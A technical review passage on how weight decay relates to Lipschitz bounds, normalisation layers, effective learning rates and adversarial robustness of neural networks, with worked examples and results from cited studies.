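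Weight decay penalises the square of the norm rather than the norm itself, but the two penalties give the same classifier when their gradients match at the solution. With an average loss over N examples and a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², they match when c = Nλ‖w‖, which is an average budget of λ‖w‖ per example. For λ = 0.0005 and a weight vector of length 1.4, that budget is 0.0007. An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.25 can move every test input about 360 times as far. Ordinary weight decay therefore trains a linear classifier against worst-case perturbations, but only very small ones.

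The result also applies to distribution shift if the test set is treated as a perturbed copy of the training set, as Xu and colleagues do. As long as the perturbations add up to no more than c, the penalty limits how much the loss can rise from the training set to the test set. The examples don't have to be independent draws from one distribution, but the shift has to be small, and fog over every photograph would far exceed the limit of 0.0007 per image.

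A test of robust accuracy gives each example its own budget, so the attacker can perturb every example by up to ε. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because they considered separate ones overly conservative. With separate budgets, the loss on each example becomes max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖∗). Because the norm is inside the max, it affects the loss only on examples that are misclassified or close to the boundary, whereas weight decay penalizes the weights however well the model fits the data.

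### Scaling the loss and translating the data

Galloway and colleagues use this difference to compare weight decay with adversarial training in logistic regression. Let d(x) be the distance from an input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The score is then ‖w‖d(x), where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm, and the loss on an example is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert\,y\,d(x)}\big).$$

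Rescaling w and b together leaves the boundary in place but changes how quickly the loss falls with distance from it, and so how much each example influences the boundary's position. That influence depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the score. At ‖w‖ = 5, the slope is 0.076 for a correctly classified example at distance 0.5 and 0.00005 for one at distance 2, so the distant example has almost no influence. At ‖w‖ = 0.5, the slopes are 0.44 and 0.27.

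Weight decay keeps w short, which makes the boundary depend on most of the data instead of the few examples nearest to it. With strong decay, the weight vector points roughly from the mean of one class to the mean of the other. When Galloway and colleagues trained a model with an L2 penalty to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, its weights started out random and ended close to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7.

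Adversarial training moves the data. The worst perturbation of L2 size ε shifts each example by ε towards the boundary and, if ε is large enough, across it. The loss becomes

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert\,(y\,d(x)-\epsilon)}\big).$$

With ε = 1, an example 0.5 on the correct side of the decision boundary counts as 0.5 on the wrong side. If the perturbation is limited in L-infinity norm, the same calculation subtracts ε times the L1 norm of the weights from the score.

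Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that a penalty inside the loss has the advantage of disappearing once the model classifies an example confidently enough. Galloway and colleagues reply that this works only when the perturbation size ε is small. When ε exceeds most examples' distance to the boundary, nearly all the data end up on the wrong side and training becomes unstable, whereas too much weight decay only makes the model underfit. They conclude that weight decay is the sounder method, although they expect the two to complement each other when perturbations are small.

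The argument shows that weight decay is more stable than adversarial training, but not that it is more robust. The decay coefficient does not specify the size or norm of the perturbations to resist. A boundary midway between the class means is far from typical examples, but it can misclassify unusual ones that a closer fit would get right. The instability of adversarial training at large ε is also not evidence against using it at the small values of ε common in image experiments.

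### From the L2 penalty to a bound for deep networks

For deep networks, the usual argument bounds the Lipschitz constant one layer at a time. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) derive the constant for a fully connected layer in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*. The layer computes Wx + b from its input x, where W is a matrix of weights. If two inputs differ by a, the outputs differ by Wa, because b cancels. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest possible ratio of ‖Wa‖ to ‖a‖, known as the operator norm of W.

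This norm also depends on how we measure the changes. If we use L2 length for both input and output, it is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. If we use the L-infinity norm for both, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row.

Common activation functions do not increase differences. The ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so two numbers never end up further apart than they started. A change of length ε in the input grows to at most ‖W₁‖ε after the first layer, at most ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ε after the second, and so on. For a network f with D layers,

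$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{l=1}^{D}\lVert W_l\rVert_2 ,$$

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm.

Relating spectral norms to the L2 penalty takes two more inequalities, because weight decay does not penalise spectral norms directly. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so it is never greater than the Frobenius norm.

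The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means says that the product of D non-negative numbers is at most the D-th power of their average. Applied to the squared Frobenius norms, it gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\le\;\prod_{l=1}^{D}\lVert W_l\rVert_F\;\le\;\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{l=1}^{D}\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\right)^{D/2}=\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{D}\right)^{D/2}.$$

If we ignore the constants b, ‖w‖² is the sum of squared weights in the L2 penalty, so the penalty bounds the Lipschitz constant. In a ten-layer network, the bound scales with the fifth power of ‖w‖², so reducing ‖w‖² by 10% multiplies the bound by 0.9⁵, or 0.59, which lowers it by 41%.

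### The bound becomes vacuous with depth

Each inequality loses some accuracy, and the losses multiply from layer to layer. Suppose a network has 512 units per layer, a ReLU after each layer, and random Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 0.05 × 512 = 25.6 and a spectral norm of about 2.26. But a typical small perturbation shrinks to about 0.8 of its length at each layer, because the ReLU sets roughly half the units to zero. The table gives the resulting factors for the whole network.

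| Layers | Bound from Frobenius norms | Bound from spectral norms | Effect on a typical perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17,000 | 12 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3,500 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 1.8 × 10⁴² | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.001 |

The last column does not measure adversarial robustness, because the worst perturbation grows more than a typical one and trained weights are not random. But a bound of 10¹⁴ is too loose to be useful.

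To make the bound useful by bringing the last expression in the derivation down to 1, the typical weight in these layers would have to be 1/512, or about 0.002. A typical signal would then shrink 32-fold at each layer and about 10¹⁵-fold over ten layers, so the network would give almost the same output for every input. Training could avoid this only by concentrating each layer's weights on a few directions, because the Frobenius and spectral norms are equal only for a matrix that responds to a single direction of its input.

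Networks with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, have the same difficulty. Gouk and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of such a block by 1 plus the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. Even if that product is 1 in every block, the bound for the whole network doubles with each block and exceeds a billion after 30.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with a 145-million-parameter transformer language model in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. Standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so they modified it, removed the normalisation layers, and capped the norm of every weight matrix during training. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the model predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. A version that matched the baseline had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

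On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that version was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from its worst case. This evidence is indirect, because the size of activations on ordinary text doesn't measure how much they change when the input is perturbed.

Looking at paths through the network instead of whole layers gives tighter bounds. In *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks*, Latorre, Rolland and colleagues (2020) do this for networks with one hidden layer. They multiply the absolute values of the two weights on each path from an input through a hidden unit to an output, then add up the products. The sum bounds the Lipschitz constant when input changes are measured in the L-infinity norm and output changes in the L1 norm, and it never exceeds the corresponding product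 of layer norms.

The layer product can be much larger than the path sum. Suppose a network has one input, one output and two hidden units. The first unit has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, and the second has 0.1 and 10. The path sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The layer product is 10 × 10.1 = 101, because it combines the first unit's large incoming weight with the second unit's large outgoing weight, although no path contains both.

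Latorre and colleagues also cite a large empirical comparison in which the product of spectral norms correlated negatively with generalisation. A lower product alone is therefore not reliable evidence of a better network.

### Why smoothness is not the same as robustness

Even an exact Lipschitz constant does not determine robustness. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by ten makes its Lipschitz constant ten times smaller but leaves every prediction unchanged, on both clean and attacked inputs. Newhouse and colleagues cite the general case, in which dividing the scores by L turns any classifier with Lipschitz constant L into one with constant 1. Galloway and colleagues therefore call the argument that a small Lipschitz constant implies robustness incomplete.

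In a ReLU network without bias terms or normalisation layers, halving every weight halves each layer's output for a given input, so ten layers divide the scores by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The Lipschitz constant and the margin fall by the same factor.

What matters is the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant. If an input moves by ε, the vector of scores moves by at most Lε in L2 length, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 Lε. An input with margin m therefore keeps its predicted class under every L2 perturbation smaller than

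$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, r is 0.21. Dividing the scores by ten reduces the margin to 0.3 and the constant to 1, so r is still 0.21. For an input with a margin of 10, robustness at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5 is guaranteed only if the network's Lipschitz constant is below about 14. Of the bounds in the table above, only the spectral bound for three layers is low enough.

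Weight decay can improve this ratio because the training loss is lower when margins are large. Suppose a linear classifier must give every training example a score with the correct sign and a size of at least 1. The nearest examples then lie at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the shortest weight vector that meets this condition gives the largest distance. Reducing ‖w‖ from 4 to 2 under the same condition doubles the distance from 0.25 to 0.5, which makes the examples nearest the boundary more robust to L2 perturbations.

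The corresponding argument for a deep network is weaker. Substituting the L2 penalty's bound for L shows that the distance to the nearest error is at least

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{D}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\right)^{D/2}.$$

Reducing ‖w‖ at a fixed margin raises this guaranteed minimum. But when the true distance is 10¹⁴ times larger than the minimum, the minimum can rise a great deal while the true distance stays the same or falls. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some benefit from weight decay in deep networks, but it doesn't predict the size of the benefit or guarantee that there is one.

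The Lipschitz constant is also a maximum over all possible inputs, so it may be large only because the network is steep where no data lie, which does no harm on the test set. Penalising the slope at the training inputs instead can leave the network steep elsewhere, as *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (Liu, Williams and colleagues, 2022) shows. They trained a network to change one shape into another as a control value went from 0 to 1, and penalised the rate of change at 1/3 and 2/3. The network became smooth at those two points, but the shape still changed elsewhere, mostly between 0 and 1/3.

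### Which functions does a Gaussian prior favour?

The bounds concern the steepest function that weights of a given size can produce. A prior on the weights also makes some functions more probable than others, and Neal (1994) worked out which ones for very wide networks. He started from the view that a prior on weights has no direct meaning, and that what matters is the distribution over functions it implies.

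The output of a network with one hidden layer of H units is a sum of H independent random contributions, one from each unit. If the output weights are Gaussian with variance proportional to 1/H, the distribution of the network's function approaches a Gaussian process as H grows. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Neal found that functions from this process can be smooth, Brownian or fractional Brownian, depending on the activation function and the prior on the input-to-hidden weights.

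A Brownian function is as jagged as the path of a randomly jostled particle. One arises when each hidden unit switches from −1 to 1 as a single input passes a random threshold. When the input moves by h, only the units whose thresholds it crosses change, and their share is proportional to h. The variance of the change in output is then also proportional to h, so a typical change is proportional to √h. If the hidden units are smooth, the change in each unit is proportional to h, and so is the change in output.

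In suitable units, moving the input by 0.0001 changes the smooth function by about 0.0001 and the Brownian one by about 0.01. The ratio of output change to input change is about 1 for the smooth function and about 100 for the Brownian one, and the Brownian ratio grows without limit as the input change shrinks. So in the limit of infinite width, a typical function from the Brownian prior has no finite Lipschitz constant, even though every weight in the network is modest in size.

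Fractional Brownian functions follow a similar law with a power of h other than one half. Large input weights make even a smooth activation function, such as tanh, behave like a step function, so the prior on those weights matters.

Halving the standard deviation of the prior on the output weights halves all changes in the output and all the scores. This is again only a change of scale, so these functions remain just as jagged. The prior on the input weights can affect how abruptly the function changes. Weight decay with a single coefficient narrows both priors together and does not adjust for the network's width. If the output weights keep the same prior standard deviation, a network with 100 times as many hidden units typically has outputs ten times as large.

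### Penalising the Lipschitz constant directly

Weight decay is an inefficient way to get a small Lipschitz constant, because it shrinks every singular value of a weight matrix by the same proportion. Suppose a matrix has singular values 4, 1 and 0.5, and the target for its spectral norm is 1. Scaling all the weights gives singular values of 1, 0.25 and 0.125, while reducing only the values above the target gives 1, 1 and 0.5. Both matrices contribute the same factor to the product bound, but the second keeps more of what the layer has learned.

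In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) measured this drawback on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. They computed the Lipschitz bound by a method that accounts for the limited slope of the activation function, which gives a tighter bound than the product of spectral norms. They then trained one network with an L2 penalty and another with a penalty on the bound itself, choosing the penalty strengths so that the two networks' bounds would be roughly equal.

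| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 seconds |
| L2 | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 seconds |
| Lipschitz bound | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 seconds |

The L2 penalty made the network smoother, reducing the bound to a tenth, but it also lowered accuracy by six percentage points. The direct penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but training with it took 45 times as long. When Pauli and colleagues added random noise to the test images, the network with the direct penalty had an advantage only at low noise levels. They did not test adversarial perturbations.

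Liu and colleagues obtained a similar ranking with networks that encode and reconstruct MNIST digits. They measured the squared size of the network's derivative at every training example. Its maximum was 23.7 without a penalty, 21.2 with an L2 penalty, 17.4 with an L1 penalty and 9.4 with their Lipschitz penalty. The averages were all between 1.01 and 1.02, so the penalties differed mainly in their effect on the steepest points. A one-step attack on the network's internal code for each digit changed the output by 0.06 on average without a penalty and by 0.03 with the Lipschitz penalty.

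Researchers disagree about how to combine the layers in such a penalty. Yoshida and Miyato proposed adding the layers' squared spectral norms. Liu and colleagues object that the network's Lipschitz bound is the product of the layer bounds and grows exponentially with depth, so a coefficient that suits five layers has a different effect on ten. They penalize this product instead.

*The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks* (Couellan, 2019) gives another reason to penalize the product. Two layers with one weight each have the same bound on how much the output can change whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 4 and 0.25. A penalty on the product is also the same for both pairs, so it lets one layer grow while the other shrinks. An L2 penalty is much lower for the first pair, whose squares sum to 2 rather than 16.06.

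In a small test on Boston house prices, Couellan's product penalty gave the lowest error at every level of input noise. That network had a Lipschitz bound of 12.3, compared with 10.0 for the network without a penalty, so a smaller bound can't explain the improvement. The improvement must come from the extra freedom that Couellan describes or from some other effect on training.

A hard limit on each layer's norm avoids the choice between penalizing the sum of the norms and penalizing their product. Gouk and colleagues impose one by rescaling any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a set value. Ordinary weight decay with coefficient λ has a similar effect when used with Muon, a recent training algorithm that limits the spectral norm of each update to the learning rate η. At each step, decay removes ληs from a spectral norm of s and the update adds at most η, so the norm can't grow beyond 1/λ.

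For λ = 0.1, the limit is 10 per layer. Under AdamW, the corresponding limit of 10 applies to each weight. A 512 by 512 matrix whose weights all equal 10 has a spectral norm of 5,120.

Newhouse and colleagues compared methods of limiting weight size by training 1,600 small networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 transformers on Shakespeare's text. With weight decay, the Muon optimiser reached a lower loss than AdamW with a smaller Lipschitz bound. On CIFAR-10, Muon combined with any of three other methods came within one percentage point of its accuracy with weight decay, and had a smaller Lipschitz bound. One of the three, spectral normalisation, scales down the whole weight matrix to limit its largest singular value. The other two cap all singular values above a target. Methods that adjust only the largest singular value did not come as close to the accuracy of Muon with weight decay.

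They also attacked two of the CIFAR-10 networks, both with a clean accuracy of about 45%. The first was trained with Muon and a cap on singular values and had a bound of 15.2. The second was trained with AdamW and weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. The first network's accuracy fell more slowly as the L2 attacks grew larger. It also gave the correct class a lower average probability on unaltered images, as one would expect if its scores were smaller. Since the networks differed in both training algorithm and constraint, the comparison does not show how much of the robustness came from the smaller bound.

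## What rescaling and normalisation layers do to the limit

The size of a network's weights limits its slope, but many different settings of the weights compute the same function. In a ReLU network, the L2 penalty can be small for some of these settings and large for others. When normalisation follows a layer, that layer's penalty can fall almost to zero without changing the output. The effect of weight decay on the function therefore depends on the architecture.

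### Shifting weight from one layer to another

Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, and the same holds for any positive factor. In a network with one hidden layer, one can therefore multiply the first weight matrix by a positive number a and divide the second by a without changing any output:

$$\tfrac1a W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(aW_1x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x).$$

The penalty does change. Suppose the two matrices have Frobenius norms of 6 and 1.5, so their squared weights sum to 36 + 2.25 = 38.25. With a = ½, both norms become 3 and the sum falls to 18. With a = 2, the norms become 12 and 0.75 and the sum rises to about 145.

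Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, conclude that weight decay is ineffective in such networks, because training can lower the penalty by shifting weight between layers instead of simplifying the function. They argue that depth makes this worse. In a network of D layers, the smallest sum of squares that shifting can reach is

$$D\left(\prod_{l=1}^{D}\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\right)^{1/D}.$$

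Doubling one layer's norm multiplies this minimum by 4^(1/D), where D is the number of layers. The factor is 2 for two layers, 1.15 for ten and 1.05 for thirty, so in a very deep network the penalty barely rises in relative terms.

### What the penalty measures once the layers balance

Training can exploit a shift only until the layers balance. At a minimum of the penalised loss no shift can lower the penalty any further, and the derivation by Liu, Cui and Chan shows that all layers then have the same norm. For two layers,

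$$\min_a\Big(a^2\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\tfrac{1}{a^2}\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\Big)=2\,\lVert W_1\rVert_F\lVert W_2\rVert_F .$$

In the example this is 2 × 6 × 1.5 = 18. Rescaling leaves the product of the norms at 9, so training has to reduce that product to get below 18. The product bounds the Lipschitz constant, so the penalty does constrain the function.

The argument about depth is also weaker than it looks, because a deeper network has a larger penalty to begin with. Suppose every layer has a sum of squares S. Doubling one layer's norm and then rebalancing the layers adds 2S to the total sum of squares with two layers, 1.49S with ten and 1.42S with thirty. The addition never falls below about 1.39S, so adding depth to a two-layer network weakens this part of the penalty by less than a third.

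Rescaling also works on single hidden units, which makes the penalty a better measure of the function. The earlier network has one input, one output and two hidden units, one with weights 10 and 0.1 and the other with 0.1 and 10. Its two layers already have equal norms, so rescaling whole layers cannot lower its sum of squared weights, 200.02. Rescaling each unit separately turns all four weights into 1 and lowers the sum to 4, which is twice the path sum, the tighter of the two limits on this network's slope.

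Weight decay takes time to balance the layers. Shifting scale from one layer to another leaves the loss unchanged, so small gradient steps on the loss alone change both layers' squared norms by the same amount. Only decay reduces the difference between the squared norms, by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step. At a learning rate of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the difference halves every 6,900 steps, or about 18 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Short training runs or low learning rates can therefore leave the layers unbalanced.

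Liu, Cui and Chan tested a penalty on the product of the layer norms, combined with a term that favours sparse weights. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network, from 90.72% with weight decay to 91.06%. Accuracy under a PGD attack with a limit of 0.03 rose from 13.13% to 16.23%. For a wide residual network, accuracy under the same attack rose from 2.03% to 3.03%, but at a limit of 0.01 it fell from 21.25% to 16.71%. The gains are small and uneven, and some may come from the sparsity term.

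### Layers with normalisation after them

Normalisation removes the link between weight size and function altogether. In batch normalisation, a unit computes its weighted sum w·x, subtracts the mean μ of that sum over a batch of examples, and divides by its standard deviation s:

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x-\mu}{s}+\beta .$$

The scale γ and shift β are trained parameters. Doubling w also doubles μ and s, so y stays the same. Layer normalisation takes the mean and standard deviation over all units in a layer for a single example, so doubling the whole weight matrix leaves the output the same.

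Weights followed by a normalisation layer can shrink without any other layer growing to compensate. Halving them leaves the loss unchanged and cuts their penalty to a quarter, and one can repeat this indefinitely. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that the L2 penalty does not make the function simpler when normalisation follows.

The Bayesian reading fails for these weights too. Shrinking them always lowers the penalised loss, so it has no minimum and there is no MAP estimate. The prior's width also has no effect on the functions sampled from the posterior, because the normalised layer uses only the weight vector's direction. A Gaussian weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever its length. Priors with standard deviations of 0.2 and 2 therefore give the same distribution over functions, both before and after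 conditioning on the data. If two decay coefficients produce different networks, the difference comes from the training algorithm.

The same cancellation applies to smoothness in the input. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed values of μ and s, so the steepest slope of a unit before its activation function is γ‖w‖/s. With γ = 1, ‖w‖ = 2 and s = 0.5, the slope is 4. Halving the weights halves both ‖w‖ and s, so the slope is still 4. A Lipschitz bound that multiplies the weight norms and ignores the normalisation would fall by half, although the function has not changed.

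The slope depends on γ and the direction of w. If the layer's inputs have a standard deviation of 0.25 along that direction, the slope is γ/0.25. The unit is therefore steep when w points in a direction along which the inputs hardly vary, however short w is.

### Why halving the weights quadruples the effective learning rate

Decay still matters in these layers because it changes how far each training step turns the weight vector. The loss satisfies L(αw) = L(w) for every positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

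$$\nabla L(\alpha w)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla L(w).$$

Halving the weight norm doubles the length of the gradient, so a step with the same learning rate is also twice as long. Because the weight vector is half as long, this step turns it by four times the angle.

For example, let a weight vector have length 2, its gradient length 0.1, and let the learning rate be 0.1. The step has length 0.01 and turns the vector by 0.01/2 = 0.005 radians. At length 1 the gradient is 0.2, the step is 0.02 and the turn is 0.02 radians. The effective learning rate is therefore

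$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Under Adam, which divides out most of the gradient's size, halving the norm only doubles the effective rate, and the formula becomes η/‖w‖.

Moving along w does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w and every gradient step lengthens the vector slightly. Without decay the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling. With decay, growth and shrinkage can balance. Writing r for the norm and G for the length of the gradient at norm 1, the balance requires

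$$r^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2r^2+\frac{\eta^2G^2}{r^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r^4\approx\frac{\eta G^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The vector then turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step, so quadrupling λ doubles the angle. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is about 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees.

Van Laarhoven derived this fourth-root law for the norm. His paper prints the effective rate as proportional to √(η/λ), but dividing η by the squared norm gives √(ηλ). This also fits his finding that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to λ. In his CIFAR-10 experiments, test error was roughly constant wherever the effective rate was constant. When he reset the weights to norm 1 after each step, λ had almost no effect unless it was large.

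*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites a proof by Li and Arora that an exponentially increasing learning rate can replace weight decay on scale-invariant weights, meaning weights whose overall size does not affect the output. Under plain gradient descent with the values above, the learning rate would have to grow by 0.01% per step, which would make it about 2,500 times higher after 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

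The balance may be unstable. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (Amin, Chang and Khanna, 2026) derives an exact rule for how the effective learning rate changes from one step to the next and applies it to a fully solvable normalised linear regression. In that model, the balance is unstable at any constant learning rate with decay, so small deviations grow and the effective rate keeps rising and falling. The paper also shows that growth of the norm corrects the effective rate more weakly under Adam than under gradient descent.

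### Which parameters the argument leaves out

The output layer usually has no normalisation after it, so shrinking its weights does shrink the scores. In a plain stack of layers, multiplying a hidden layer's scale parameters γ and shift parameters β by the same positive number multiplies the output of its ReLUs by that number, and the next normalisation layer removes the factor. Van Laarhoven therefore counts only the scale parameters of the last normalised layer as really regularised. The argument applies to fewer scale parameters in a residual network, because γ can also set how much a block's output contributes when it is added to the skip connection.

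Shrinking the scores alone does not change robustness, but a penalty on the output layer can lead to a wider margin, as in any linear classifier. That margin is a distance in the space of features computed by the earlier layers, and the penalty does not limit how far a small change in the input moves those features.

The argument also applies only partly to many language models. Chou points out that in Llama 3, a transformer language model, most layers are not immediately followed by normalisation. Normalisation comes before each block, and the block's output is added to a running sum, so the size of many weight matrices still affects the function the network computes.

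In such models the weight norm still depends on the training settings, as in Chou's formula for AdamW. On similar transformers, *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) finds that the singular values of each weight matrix scale with √(η/λ), and that the largest one also grows roughly as the 0.75th power of the network's width.

### Three mechanisms found in 2018

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested whether the effective learning rate explains the benefits of weight decay. Decay raised the test accuracy of a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 from 73.61% to 77.73%, although batch normalisation followed every layer but the last. Applying decay to the last layer made little difference, so almost all the benefit came from the normalised layers, where, according to the invariance argument, the penalty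 should not constrain the function.

They then trained a network without decay and, after each pass through the data, rescaled every normalised layer to the norm it had in the network with decay. Rescaling did not change the network's predictions, but it gave both networks the same effective learning rate. This closed nearly all of the accuracy gap, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest. They favour the explanation that a higher effective rate improves generalisation by making training noisier.

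Their second mechanism directly concerns smoothness. It applies to networks without batch normalisation trained with K-FAC, an algorithm that uses an approximate curvature matrix to set its steps. For a linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, they proved that weight decay under K-FAC penalises the squared size of the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the inputs. They also measured this quantity in trained nonlinear networks.

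| Network | Training algorithm | Squared Jacobian norm, no decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Stochastic gradient descent | 564 | 142 |
| VGG16 | K-FAC | 498 | 51 |
| ResNet32 | Stochastic gradient descent | 2,765 | 1,074 |
| ResNet32 | K-FAC | 2,115 | 64 |

Weight decay made the outputs of all these networks less sensitive to the input. For VGG16 trained with gradient descent, the typical derivative with respect to the input fell by half. The networks became more robust only if their margins fell by a smaller factor than their derivatives. The two are linked because, in a ReLU network without bias terms, the scores equal the Jacobian times the input, as Zhang and colleagues also prove.

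The third mechanism is specific to K-FAC and similar algorithms, which add a small constant to the curvature and divide the gradient by the sum. In a normalised layer, curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the weight norm. If the constant is 0.001 and the curvature is 0.01 at norm 1, the curvature is only 0.0001 at norm 10, so the constant dominates and the algorithm behaves like ordinary gradient descent. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small.

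### Weight decay in modern training

Besides scale invariance, experiments give another reason to doubt that the penalty explains generalisation. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with the same λ but different learning rates, then lowered all the learning rates to the same small value. Several runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and hence the same penalised loss, but different test errors. These solutions are equally probable under the Gaussian prior, so the prior cannot explain why some generalise better.

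They attribute the difference to noise during training. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by enlarging its scores. The loss then approaches zero, and so does the random variation between gradients from different batches. Weight decay limits the growth of the weights, which keeps both the loss and the noise above zero. They conjecture that this noise leads training towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, networks with the same product ηλ had similar test errors, and the best value was about 0.005.

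Large language models train on most of their text only once, so overfitting is a minor concern. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap between training and test loss even without decay. Decay still lowered the final training loss. When they removed decay and adjusted the learning rate to reproduce the effective rate η/‖w‖, the loss followed the same course as with decay, although the model is not exactly scale-invariant. This worked only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in language model training, the runs without decay diverged.

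They write in the abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in the conclusion they say "seldom". The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because they tested a limited range of networks, none of them truly large, and measured test error rather than robustness.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) reduces the decay coefficient in proportion to the learning rate as training proceeds, so the implied prior is no longer fixed. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent then approaches stationary points of the original loss, without the shift towards zero that a Gaussian prior would cause. With this schedule and the Muon optimiser, a 932-million-parameter language model reached the same validation loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. This suggests that the benefit of decay does not come from the prior, since removing the prior's influence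 on the final solution did not hurt performance.

### Sharpness in the weights is not smoothness in the input

Much of this research measures sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Adversarial robustness depends instead on how the scores respond when the input changes.

*Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) shows that halving the weights before a normalisation layer quadruples the curvature of the loss along those weights. But the network's output stays the same for every input, so adversarial perturbations are exactly as effective as before.

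The extra curvature can destabilise training, because gradient descent is stable only while the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. If the sharpness is 80 at a weight norm of 1, the norm must stay above 2, because sharpness falls with the square of the norm, and strong decay can push the norm below that. Li and colleagues found that stronger decay produced more sudden jumps in the loss of a 187-million-parameter transformer and of a residual network. In small networks on MNIST, the jumps appeared only with batch or layer normalisation.

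Decay can also have the opposite effect on sharpness. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step. Sharpness normally rises during such training to about 2/η, then oscillates around that value. Decay slowed the rise in every architecture they tested, and in convolutional networks it also damped the oscillations.

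In a fully connected network with 200 hidden units, trained with a learning rate of 0.02 and a decay coefficient of 0.02, sharpness levelled off at about 80, below the 99.98 predicted by the simple theory. The proposed explanation is that shrinking the weights lowers sharpness, and with enough decay this effect is stronger than training's tendency to raise it. The loss still rose and fell from step to step at 80, so Saether and colleagues warn against treating low sharpness as proof of stable training. They also found that stronger decay made the outputs less sensitive to changes in the weights, but they did not measure sensitivity to the input.

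The two kinds of sensitivity do have a mathematical connection. Suppose the first layer computes z = W₁x, and let δ be the gradient of one score with respect to z. The gradient of that score is δxᵀ with respect to W₁ and W₁ᵀδ with respect to x. Therefore

$$\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert\;\le\;\lVert W_1\rVert_2\,\frac{\lVert\nabla_{W_1}f\rVert_F}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Low sensitivity to the first layer's weights thus limits sensitivity to the input, but the limit also depends on the size of those weights. If W₁ has a spectral norm of 2, the weight gradient has length 3 and the input has length 10, the slope in the input is at most 2 × 3 / 10 = 0.6. With layer normalisation after W₁, halving W₁ doubles the weight gradient to 6, so the limit is still 0.6.

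## Experiments on adversarial perturbation in ordinarily trained networks

Researchers test how much weight decay helps in practice by training networks on unaltered images, varying the decay or the size of the weights, and attacking the trained networks. Strong decay clearly improves robustness on handwritten digits, but the evidence for larger networks is much weaker.

Very large scores can make a gradient-based attack miss harmful perturbations, which is one form of gradient masking. Weight decay makes scores smaller, so this form of masking would make the network trained without decay look more robust than it is. It therefore can't explain a gain in robustness from decay.

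### The early verdicts

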